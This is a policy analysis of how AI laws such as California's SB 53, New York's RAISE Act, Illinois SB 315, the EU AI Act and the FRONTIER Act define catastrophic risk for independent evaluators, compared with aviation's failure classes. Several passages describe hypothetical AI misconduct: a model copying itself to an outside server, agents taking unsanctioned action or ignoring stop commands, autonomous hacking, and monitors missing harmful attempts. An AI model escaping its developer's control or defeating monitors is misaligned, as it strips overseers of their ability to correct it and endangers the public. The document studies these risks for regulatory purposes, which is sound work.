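# Defining harm and systemic risk in laws that call for independent evaluation of AI models

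## What a definition of harm does in an evaluation law

In an independent evaluation of an AI model, a person or body outside the company that built it tests the model, or reviews the company's safety work, and reports its own findings. Government institutes do some of this work, and private evaluators, some commercial and some non-profit, do the rest. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests models for dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has agreements to examine models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute. In the United States, independent evaluation still depends on the developer's consent, because the first state requirement for outside audits does not begin until 2028.

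A law that requires evaluation has to give the evaluator a mandate, which sets what the evaluator examines and what it must reach a conclusion about. The mandate's scope depends on which developers and models the law covers, which harms count, and what question the evaluator answers. A drafter who gets any one of these right can still produce a poor law by getting the others wrong.

### The three elements of scope

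Coverage usually depends on size. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models above 10^25 operations, and the European AI Office can add smaller models by designating them. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Choosing the lower threshold therefore raises the count from three models to about eighteen, regardless of how a law defines harm.

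The US state laws' definitions of harm cover only very large losses of life or property from listed causes, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The EU regime also covers damage to fundamental rights and to society.

An evaluator can check compliance or assess risk. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law or its own safety framework requires (the framework is its published account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks). A developer with a weak framework can therefore pass the audit with no violations found. A risk assessment judges how likely and how severe the harm from the model is, regardless of what the developer has documented.

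One element can limit the effect of another. A wide list of harms does little under a compliance audit if the developer's framework omits most of them, and a thorough risk assessment does little for a model just under the computing threshold.

### Four jobs for one definition

A single law may use its definition of harm for four purposes. The definition may determine which models need evaluation, what the evaluator looks for, when the evaluator must record a finding that something is wrong, and which incidents the developer must report.

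The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, makes the clearest attempt to keep these jobs apart by giving each its own term. A developer's size triggers the duty. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Testing covers "catastrophic risk", and the standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which compares a model's expected benefits with its risk. The reporting rules use "critical safety incident". Unlike most laws, the bill also provides for emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model over an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that one term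 serves as the evaluator's benchmark and another as the ground for emergency orders.

Even with separate terms, the jobs are partly linked through "catastrophic risk". The yardstick and the emergency power both depend on that term, so they also miss any harm that the basic definition leaves out. The size thresholds are also tied to it, because the official who may raise them must target the developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk".

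Wording that works for deciding what to test can fail for deciding what to report. Suppose a frontier model copies itself to a rented server outside the company and runs there for two days until staff find it and delete it. Nobody is hurt. California's SB 53 works well for deciding to test for this, because it lists a model evading its developer's control as one of the routes to catastrophe. But in the codified text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, loss of control or theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law therefore doesn't require the developer to report the escape unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate has published a bill text with the same definition of a critical safety incident.

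Events of roughly this kind do occur. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs. It also cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act, in which Gomez and colleagues found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that individually fall below the threshold. California's governor took up part of this problem in an executive order of September 18, 2026, which asked for expert advice on extending incident reports to loss-of-control events, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

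The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if it caused no injury. This closes the gap, but the bill never defines "loss of control", and without the injury requirement, whether an incident must be reported depends on what that term means. For example, a developer would have to decide before the deadline whether an agent that ignored a stop command for ten seconds qualifies.

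A definition of harm that suits incident reports can also be unsuitable for an evaluator's findings. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties, a single death is a serious incident that the developer must report within ten days. That threshold is sensible for reports because regulators learn from them. It would not work as a standard for findings, since no evaluator could certify that a product with many millions of users will never contribute to a death. A casualty figure that works for defining what to test also gives the evaluator little help with the finding. "More than 50 people" sets the size of the harm, but it does not settle whether an evaluator who puts the chance of such an event at one in ten thousand a year should report a deficiency.

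A narrow threshold is easiest to defend where the consequence is most drastic. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control. A court order that halts a product probably needs a threshold that firm, but it does not follow that evaluators should examine only the risks that meet it.

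### Rules and standards

Lawyers call firm wording a rule and loose wording a standard. A rule fixes its content in advance, as "more than 50 people" does, while a standard leaves someone to judge its content case by case. The original text of New York's RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, centered on a standard, requiring developers to test whether a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

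In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by whether their content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and lawmakers have to work out the right number before anyone drives, whereas a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard, and a court works out what it means afterward. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for courts and for people who must guess beforehand how a court will see their conduct. Lawmakers write a law only once, but the work of applying it recurs with every case, so Kaplow concluded that rules suit conduct that is frequent and much alike, and standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. He added that a rule may also guide behavior better, because people who find a standard hard to predict may guess wrong or not bother to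 find out what it means.

This test gives mixed results for frontier AI. There are few covered models and they change fast, which favors standards, because a detailed rule may be out of date before anyone has applied it often enough to justify the work of writing it. But the FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to be assessed at least every six months, and the case for rules is stronger when every assessment raises the same questions about the same few dangers, as these would.

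Kaplow also assumes that a court or agency gives a standard its content. Under an evaluation law, the evaluator does this first, before any harm has happened and usually while being paid by the developer. This is a reason to be more cautious about standards than his analysis alone suggests. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by fixing some of the content at the licensing stage. A private evaluator would need a federal license as an independent verification organization (IVO), and to get one it would have to submit a plan with its benchmarks and methods to the Department of Commerce for approval. The approved plan would make the statute's loose phrase more definite before the evaluator sees a particular model.

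Most real definitions combine rules and standards. The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" (a standard) of harm to more than 50 people (a rule). People arguing over whether a definition is vague make more progress when they identify the word in dispute.

### What open-ended and over-narrow scope cost

A mandate has open-ended scope when it states no limit on the harms it covers, so the evaluator has to decide where to stop. A current example is the National AI Charter Act, a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the framework would give companies a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm, and that it does not define "AI company".

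A broad definition of harm first burdens the evaluator, who has to choose which harms to test for and then find a test, and often there is none. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a federal blueprint from OpenAI, found that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. That blueprint dealt only with severe risks, so a mandate covering "public harm" in general would be even harder to carry out. The evaluator's license may also depend on the wording. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would be immune from most lawsuits, but it would lose its license if models it had verified fell short of acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the failure, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. That gives the evaluator good reason to flag everything, which would make its reports much less useful.

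A loose definition makes the law unpredictable for developers, who would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day under the federal bill. Definitions that vary from state to state make it harder still to predict what the law requires. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, raised that concern about definitions of AI products at a December panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers speaks for companies that would prefer one national law, but the concern applies to any developer that must prepare evidence before it knows what it will have to show. Loose terms also give developers a reason to seek out the evaluator who interprets them most leniently.

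The public cannot compare evaluations when evaluators define harm differently. If one evaluator reads "public harm" as weapons and cyberattacks and another includes mass manipulation, two reports that find no harm mean different things, and few readers will notice.

A definition of harm that is too narrow also causes problems, because an evaluator who finds a danger outside it may have nowhere in the report to record it. A model that carries out thousands of small frauds, adding up to $2 billion over a year, may fall outside a definition that requires the damage to arise from "a single incident". The developer gets an assurance that is worth less than it appears. In California, a voluntary audit under the new SB 813 is relevant to a lawsuit over harm from a model but does not decide it, and a developer that also sells in Europe has to manage the wider EU risks anyway. The public may also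 trust a model more than it should. Governor Gavin Newsom gave that reason for vetoing an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, saying that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became as dangerous. He was objecting to the range of models the bill covered, but his reasoning applies just as well to a short list of harms.

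Open-ended wording causes problems for evaluators and developers from the first engagement, and they can describe those problems to legislators. The problems with narrow wording appear only when something outside the definition goes wrong, so a drafter who listens to complaints will tend to hear about the problems with open-ended wording.

### The law in December 2026

Legislatures have been reluctant to require outside evaluation. California's lawmakers added a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and New York's removed one from the RAISE Act. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept its requirement in SB 315, which the law firm Hunton calls the first state law to mandate annual independent audits of developers' safety practices. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate who may audit but don't require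 anyone to hire an auditor. The EU AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models, though signatories to its voluntary Code of Practice commit to outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which exclude the US and China, none outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

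There is no federal statute. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes safety assessment by internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced the same month, defines the systems it targets partly by what they can do, such as continuing to operate when a person tries to shut them down, so it doesn't require a casualty count, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

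The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Representative Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, published a revised summary under which more protective state laws would survive, though the full text has not been released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer could then face both a federal definition of harm and a broader state one. Three House members also announced a separate bipartisan plan on November 19, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

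Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers. The Associated Press reports that continuous independent evaluation is among the leading proposals, but lawmakers have not agreed on what a final law would contain.

| Law or proposal | Status and dates | Is outside evaluation required? | Source |
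|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | No; developers disclose whether they used it | CSIS |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, later amended | No; developers disclose whether they used it | CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026; first duties start January 1, 2027 | Yes; annual compliance audit from 2028 for large developers | Hunton |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 9, 2026; IVO criteria due by May 1, 2027; auditors must register from January 1, 2029 | No; the laws regulate auditors | Mondaq |
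| EU AI Act | Enacted June 2024 | No; internal evaluation is allowed | CSIS |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | CSIS |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House bill, introduced July 23, 2026; revision outlined November 19 | Yes; annual compliance audit, plus continuing IVO assessment of very large developers | U.S. House of Representatives |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft, reported November 5, 2026 | Yes; regular review by federally registered evaluators | Baker Botts |

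## Setting the severity threshold: the US definition of catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois now share a definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It comes from California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The definition covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss and damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

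Most of SB 53's requirements for large developers depend on this definition. Their safety frameworks and published assessments must address catastrophic risk, and the ban on misleading statements about a model's dangers covers only dangers that meet the definition. An evaluator working under any of the three laws therefore needs to know which parts of the definition a test can settle and which require judgment.

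### Likelihood and contribution

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material". An evaluator can collect evidence that a risk is foreseeable, such as a published experiment or an incident with another company's model. Researchers have written about most of the listed dangers for years, so "foreseeable" probably excludes very little. "Material" is harder to apply because it implies a minimum probability without specifying one, so two evaluators who agree on the odds of an attack can still disagree about whether the risk qualifies. A separate bill from the Illinois General Assembly used "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" instead, which seems to set a lower threshold but is no easier to measure.

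The broad list of activities includes storage and use, so the risk can come from a model that the developer has never released. For example, thieves could copy the weights, or the model could misbehave while in use inside the company. Evaluators can test the risk of theft by trying to break into the systems that hold the weights.

"Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the only cause. An uplift trial gives some evidence of the model's contribution by comparing people who attempt a task with its help to people who have only a search engine. If 12 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second produce a workable plan, the evaluator still has to decide whether a difference of eight percentage points on a planning exercise amounts to a material contribution to 51 deaths.

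### The casualty and damage figures

The casualty threshold is nearly exact when applied after a disaster. The main doubt is over "serious injury", which SB 53 doesn't define. The law's rule on urgent incident reports refers to "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that "serious injury" also includes psychiatric injury. The threshold also doesn't distinguish between harms that exceed it. An explosion that badly burns 51 people and a pandemic that kills millions both qualify, and the definition gives an evaluator no reason to spend more time on the pandemic.

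For the damage figure, "property" includes intangible property but not the value of shares. Without that exclusion, an embarrassing failure that took 1 percent off the shares of a $200 billion company would count as a $2 billion loss. The statute doesn't settle whether lost revenue counts as property. Revenue is the main loss when a cyberattack closes a port for two weeks, so an evaluator would need an economic estimate and a legal opinion before putting a number on such an attack.

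The phrase "arising from a single incident" could apply only to the property damage on a strict reading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a September hearing on the bill, applies it to deaths and injuries too. Neither the analysis nor the statute explains where one incident ends and the next begins.

### What the model has to do

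Help with weapons is the easiest item on the list to test, because specialists can compare a model's answers with their own and judge whether the help is expert-level. This item also covers misuse by people, since the model only has to assist.

The item on cyberattacks and crimes applies only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directs a model to write malware, picks the targets itself and causes $3 billion in damage, the attack probably falls outside the definition, because people supervised it throughout. This is odd, since the statute's opening findings include AI-enabled hacking among the risks that concern the legislature. The word "meaningful" is open to interpretation, however. An operator who types one instruction and comes back a week later has arguably not supervised anything, and more attacks will look like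 that as models work alone for longer. An evaluator can measure how much of an attack a model completes unaided, but deciding how little supervision is too little to be meaningful requires judgment.

Evaluators can test for evasion of control by placing a model in a sealed computing environment and checking whether it gets out. The statute does not define control, however, and it covers evasion of the user's control as well as the developer's. An agent that keeps trading after its user tells it to stop may meet this part of the definition, in which case it falls short of a catastrophic risk only because the loss is too small.

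### What the definition excludes

The exclusion that matters most to evaluators is for information already available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of any size). Evaluators can partly measure this by searching for the information themselves. This is harder when each fact is public but the combination is not. The committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students using chatbots took an hour to get a list of four candidate pandemic pathogens, methods for making them and the names of DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. A patient searcher might find many of those pieces separately. An evaluator would have to decide whether the pieces are "substantially similar" to the assembled guide, and reasonable biologists could disagree.

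The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so an evaluator can set aside harm from a lawful military operation. Evaluators cannot determine by testing whether an operation is lawful, because that is a legal question. The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

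### How the wording changed

California's first attempt, SB 1047, used the term "critical harm". The test in an early version, recorded by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, was whether a harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, which is close to what an uplift trial measures. The version that passed in August 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), relied instead on an exclusion for public information. It covered mass casualties from weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. A residual clause added unlisted grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

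SB 53's public-information exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible, whereas SB 1047's covered only what "an ordinary person" could reasonably find, so an obscure technical paper is more likely to count under SB 53. However, SB 1047 let a developer cite information that smaller AI models would already reveal, and SB 53 doesn't.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over the range of models it covered. In his veto message, as reprinted by the Assembly committee, he did not object to the $500 million figure or the list of harms, but he did ask for a law grounded in empirical evidence. He then convened a group of experts, who advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed.

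Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, followed much of that advice in SB 53. The July 2025 draft, which appears in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set the threshold at more than 100 people or $1 billion. The draft dropped the residual clause and counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". It also covered a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack. The committee's amendments then lowered the number of people from 100 to 50, but the marked-up text doesn't explain why.

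The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, raised the main objections. They told the committee that adding "scheme, or course of conduct" was contradictory and meant "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". They also argued that existing software could assist in a cyberattack, so the draft did not single out anything new about advanced AI. They suggested excluding blackmail, theft by deception, federal operations, public data, non-material contributions and cyber threats.

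By September they had much of what they wanted. The definition no longer included the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" or assistance with cyberattacks, and it now excluded federal activity, public information and non-material contributions. Extortion, theft and cyberattacks stayed on the list, but the condition attached to them was tightened from "limited human intervention" in the July draft to no meaningful oversight. The committee's September analysis lists the narrower definitions and the new exemptions among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Evasion of human control also stayed on the list, although another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, had complained that it was too abstract to be a legal test.

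New York's RAISE Act originally defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. It was also stricter on causation, requiring the developer's activities to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the bill narrower than California's because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of those activities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The amendment followed on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

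The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, repealed the old article and replaced it with California's definition, including its exclusions. This broadened New York's law on two points, since 51 casualties are now enough and the harm no longer has to be probable. The bill weakened the law in other respects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

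Illinois legislators also had an in-state alternative, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, with a threshold of 100 people, but they passed SB 315 instead. The engrossed version of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the damage threshold at $1 billion. Two law firms that reviewed the signed law give the same figure, in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. At least one press report gives $1 million, a threshold that would extend the law to ordinary commercial losses.

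| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Distinctive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | "Series of cyberattacks"; other grave harms of comparable severity |
| RAISE Act, original text | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | "Probable consequence"; "substantial factor" |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100, then more than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
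| SB 53 as enacted, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident"; "no meaningful human oversight" |

The definition therefore narrowed mostly through its qualifiers. The lower casualty figure widened it, but the qualifiers on incidents, oversight and public information excluded whole classes of harm. The legal consequences became milder over the same period. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own plans. The definition became narrower even though this lighter duty could have supported a wider one than a ban could.

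### Three cases

Suppose a model working without supervision breaks into forty hospital groups over six weeks, using the same flaw in their billing software, and each attack does $30 million in damage, for a total of $1.2 billion. Under the definition now in force in California, no single attack comes near the threshold, so a developer could argue that the episode was not legally a catastrophe. Under the July 2025 draft, the attacks would have counted as one course of conduct, and the damage would have passed $1 billion with the thirty-fourth. Under SB 1047, they would have counted as a series and passed $500 million with the seventeenth, assuming the hospitals were critical infrastructure.

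A prosecutor could reply that forty break-ins by one model through one flaw are a single incident. That argument might succeed, but a court would see that the legislature had removed the words that would have made it easy. The outcome could also depend on a technical detail unrelated to severity, since a self-spreading program that hit all forty hospitals overnight would look like one incident, while a model that attacked them one at a time would seem to have caused separate incidents.

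This also matters before a model is released. An evaluator may find that a model can reliably and cheaply carry out an intrusion that causes $30 million in damage, as often as anyone likes. The danger comes from repetition, but the definition gives the evaluator no clear way to count it. Adding "or a series of related incidents" would fix most of this problem. The trade groups' worry about scope is fair, because without a limit that phrase could allow years of unrelated fraud to be added together, but a drafter could require that the incidents share a cause and fall within a set period, such as twelve months.

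Suppose that millions of people ask a model about their medicines, that it regularly misses one dangerous drug interaction, and that 300 of them die over two years. The deaths do not come from a single incident. Even if related incidents were added together, the case would still be excluded because giving bad advice is not on the list. SB 1047's residual clause might have covered it, although a developer would have disputed whether medical errors concern "public safety and security".

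The legislature knew about harms of this kind. The committee's July analysis describes unreliable output and bias as risks that have already had real-world effects, and calls loss of human control less established. SB 53 covers loss of control but leaves out unreliable output and bias. A reasonable defense of that choice is that slow harms leave evidence in health records and lawsuits, so regulators and courts have time to respond, whereas nobody can correct a pandemic after the fact. That defense depends on someone else watching for slow harms, which SB 53 doesn't require anyone to do.

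Finally, suppose an untrained person gets past a model's safeguards and receives expert-level help with a pathogen, but the police find the laboratory before any release. The definition handles this near miss well because it covers what could happen, and an evaluator could treat the case as strong evidence of risk. But the evaluator might never hear of it, because the reporting gap described earlier for an escaped model applies here too. The committee's September analysis says developers must immediately tell law enforcement if they discover, for example, that a model helped to develop a bioweapon, but the statutory text doesn't clearly support that reading if nobody has been hurt.

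Earlier drafts had better reporting requirements. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a critical failure of safety controls that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The July 2025 committee amendments to SB 53 would have required a report the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds, which would have alerted the state before anyone attempted an attack.

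### The case for a high number

A high numerical threshold gives the parties a shared idea of scale, so nobody applying SB 53 has to debate whether a defamatory answer or a biased hiring tool is catastrophic. In July the committee defended the threshold as capturing "only the most dire situations". This focus is useful when few people can test a model for help with biological weapons. An evaluator with six weeks will probably do a more thorough job on a short list of harms than on every harm that AI might cause.

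Using the same figure in all three states also makes it easier for a developer to write one framework for them and for evaluators to compare results across them.

Supporters can also point out that SB 1047 failed, while SB 53 won the support of Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates, and then became the model for two other states. The threshold explains only part of that success, because between July and September the sponsors also gave up mandatory audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The three trade groups still opposed the bill unless it was amended. The objections that the committee reprints from their September letter concern company size, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties, but not the casualty figure, which had just been halved. Halving it seems to have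 provoked little opposition, so a drafter may be able to set a lower figure than the history suggests.

### The case against it

The definition states no probability, so an evaluator can apply the severity threshold precisely but has to decide how likely the harm must be to count. The next section describes how other industries have put numbers on both severity and probability.

The threshold also affects people who are not involved in evaluation. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who believes that a model could kill thirty people would need another ground for protection, such as a breach of the law's disclosure rules or California's general whistleblower statute. A developer that misled the public about the same danger would not break SB 53's rule on misleading statements about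 catastrophic risk.

The most serious objection is that no pre-release test produces a casualty count. A biology test shows how often a model gives correct and useful help. To estimate deaths from that result, an evaluator must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed at the steps the test did not cover, how far the biological agent would spread and how quickly doctors would respond. Each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the choice between 50 and 100 casualties makes almost no difference to a finding. Most evaluators would have reached the same answer under SB 1047's undefined term "mass casualties".

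SB 53 deals with this indirectly, by requiring large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Those thresholds are closer to being testable. The committee quotes one from Google, for a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more, and one from OpenAI, for a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In practice, evaluators will test against thresholds like these rather than the statutory figure. Developers choose their own, so two companies facing the same legal threshold may set theirs at very different levels of danger.

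## Using numbers for severity and importance: aviation, industrial accidents and banking

The state AI laws specify how large a catastrophe must be, but not how likely. US aviation has figures for both. Under 14 CFR 25.1309, the federal regulation on the systems of large passenger airplanes, manufacturers sort possible failures by the severity of the result, and the more severe the result, the rarer the failure must be. The regulation describes likelihood in words, such as "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, gives the figures in voluntary guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

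### Aviation's severity classes

Engineers analyze "failure conditions", which are the effects that one or more failures or errors have on the airplane and the people in or near it, such as a loss of all braking on landing. Four of the five classes of failure condition have a probability limit. The exception is the class for failures with no effect on safety, such as a dead seat-back screen.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Limit per flight hour |
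|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion |

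The FAA began with three categories in 1982. A final rule published in August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) added "hazardous" to the regulation, and the FAA's categories now match Europe's.

Engineers assign the severity class before they estimate any probability. They list what the airplane's systems do, work out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and classify the result. The class then determines how much proof the manufacturer must provide. A review of the design and installation is enough for a minor failure, while a catastrophic one usually requires numerical analysis as well as expert judgment. The class also sets the acceptable failure rate, so engineers who may disagree about how often a pump will fail still know what limit it has to meet.

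All of this depends on assigning the right severity class. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. Two crews, one in 2018 and one in 2019, were unable to do so, and the crashes killed 346 people. Congress passed a certification reform law in 2020, and the FAA's current guidance follows it by stressing clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that users will notice bad output, so an outside evaluator should check the developer's severity ratings as well as its test results.

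### Where "one in a billion" comes from

British regulators derived the figure in and after the 1960s, starting with their work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10 percent of those accidents came from the design of the airplane's systems. That gave a ceiling of one in 10 million for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up the probability of every such failure proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

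1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

All three inputs are round numbers, and the last was chosen mainly for convenience. A design with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would reach three times the overall ceiling. The FAA keeps the limit for each condition because airplanes certified under it have had an acceptable safety record for decades, which is better evidence for the limit than the calculation that produced it.

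Suppose a fleet has 1,000 airplanes and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would cause 0.06 accidents on average over the life of the fleet. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a failure that nobody expects to occur while airplanes of that type are in service. A hundred such conditions would cause six accidents, which may be one reason the FAA warns against reading its figures as goals for the accident rate.

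No manufacturer can test an airplane for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so engineers measure the failure rates of parts and multiply them. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup fails equally often for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A fire that reaches both pumps would make this calculation wrong, so the FAA expects manufacturers to study shared causes separately. It also does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, whatever its estimated probability. An estimate that meets the numerical limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

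### The data AI evaluators have

An AI version of this derivation would have to start from a historical accident rate. Nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe on the scale that the state laws describe, so there is no such rate. AI also lacks an agreed equivalent of the flight hour, because a short chat and an hour of unsupervised work by an agent expose people to very different dangers. The UK AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases of unsanctioned action in ten evaluation runs, but that rate per run would be hard to convert into a rate per hour of customer use.

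Testing cannot provide reliable probabilities for very rare events. If an evaluator runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure, all representative of real use.

Multiplying the failure rates of parts does not work well either, because a neural network has no parts like pumps, whose failure rates can be measured separately. Developers do add separate safeguards, such as a second model that monitors the first. If a model attempts something harmful in one run in 1,000 and the monitor misses one attempt in 100, harm gets through in one run in 100,000, but only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to the model's misbehavior. Two models with similar training may well make the same mistakes. The FAA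 counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and few AI developers could show that today.

Many AI risks also involve people who are trying to cause harm. The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the external events that engineers consider, and it describes numerical estimates of crew and maintenance errors as infeasible. Someone seeking help with a weapon will look for a prompt that works, so a safeguard that fails once in a million attempts offers little protection if that person can automate that many.

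Evaluators can more easily measure smaller, more frequent failures. They can cheaply run a model thousands of times, which nobody can do with an airplane, and count how often an agent exceeds its instructions. These counts could support numerical limits for the equivalents of "minor" and "major" failures, even while the catastrophic class depends on judgment.

Aviation has a similar problem with software. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so manufacturers use "development assurance", a planned set of checks on the requirements, design and code. The checks become stricter as the possible consequences become more severe.

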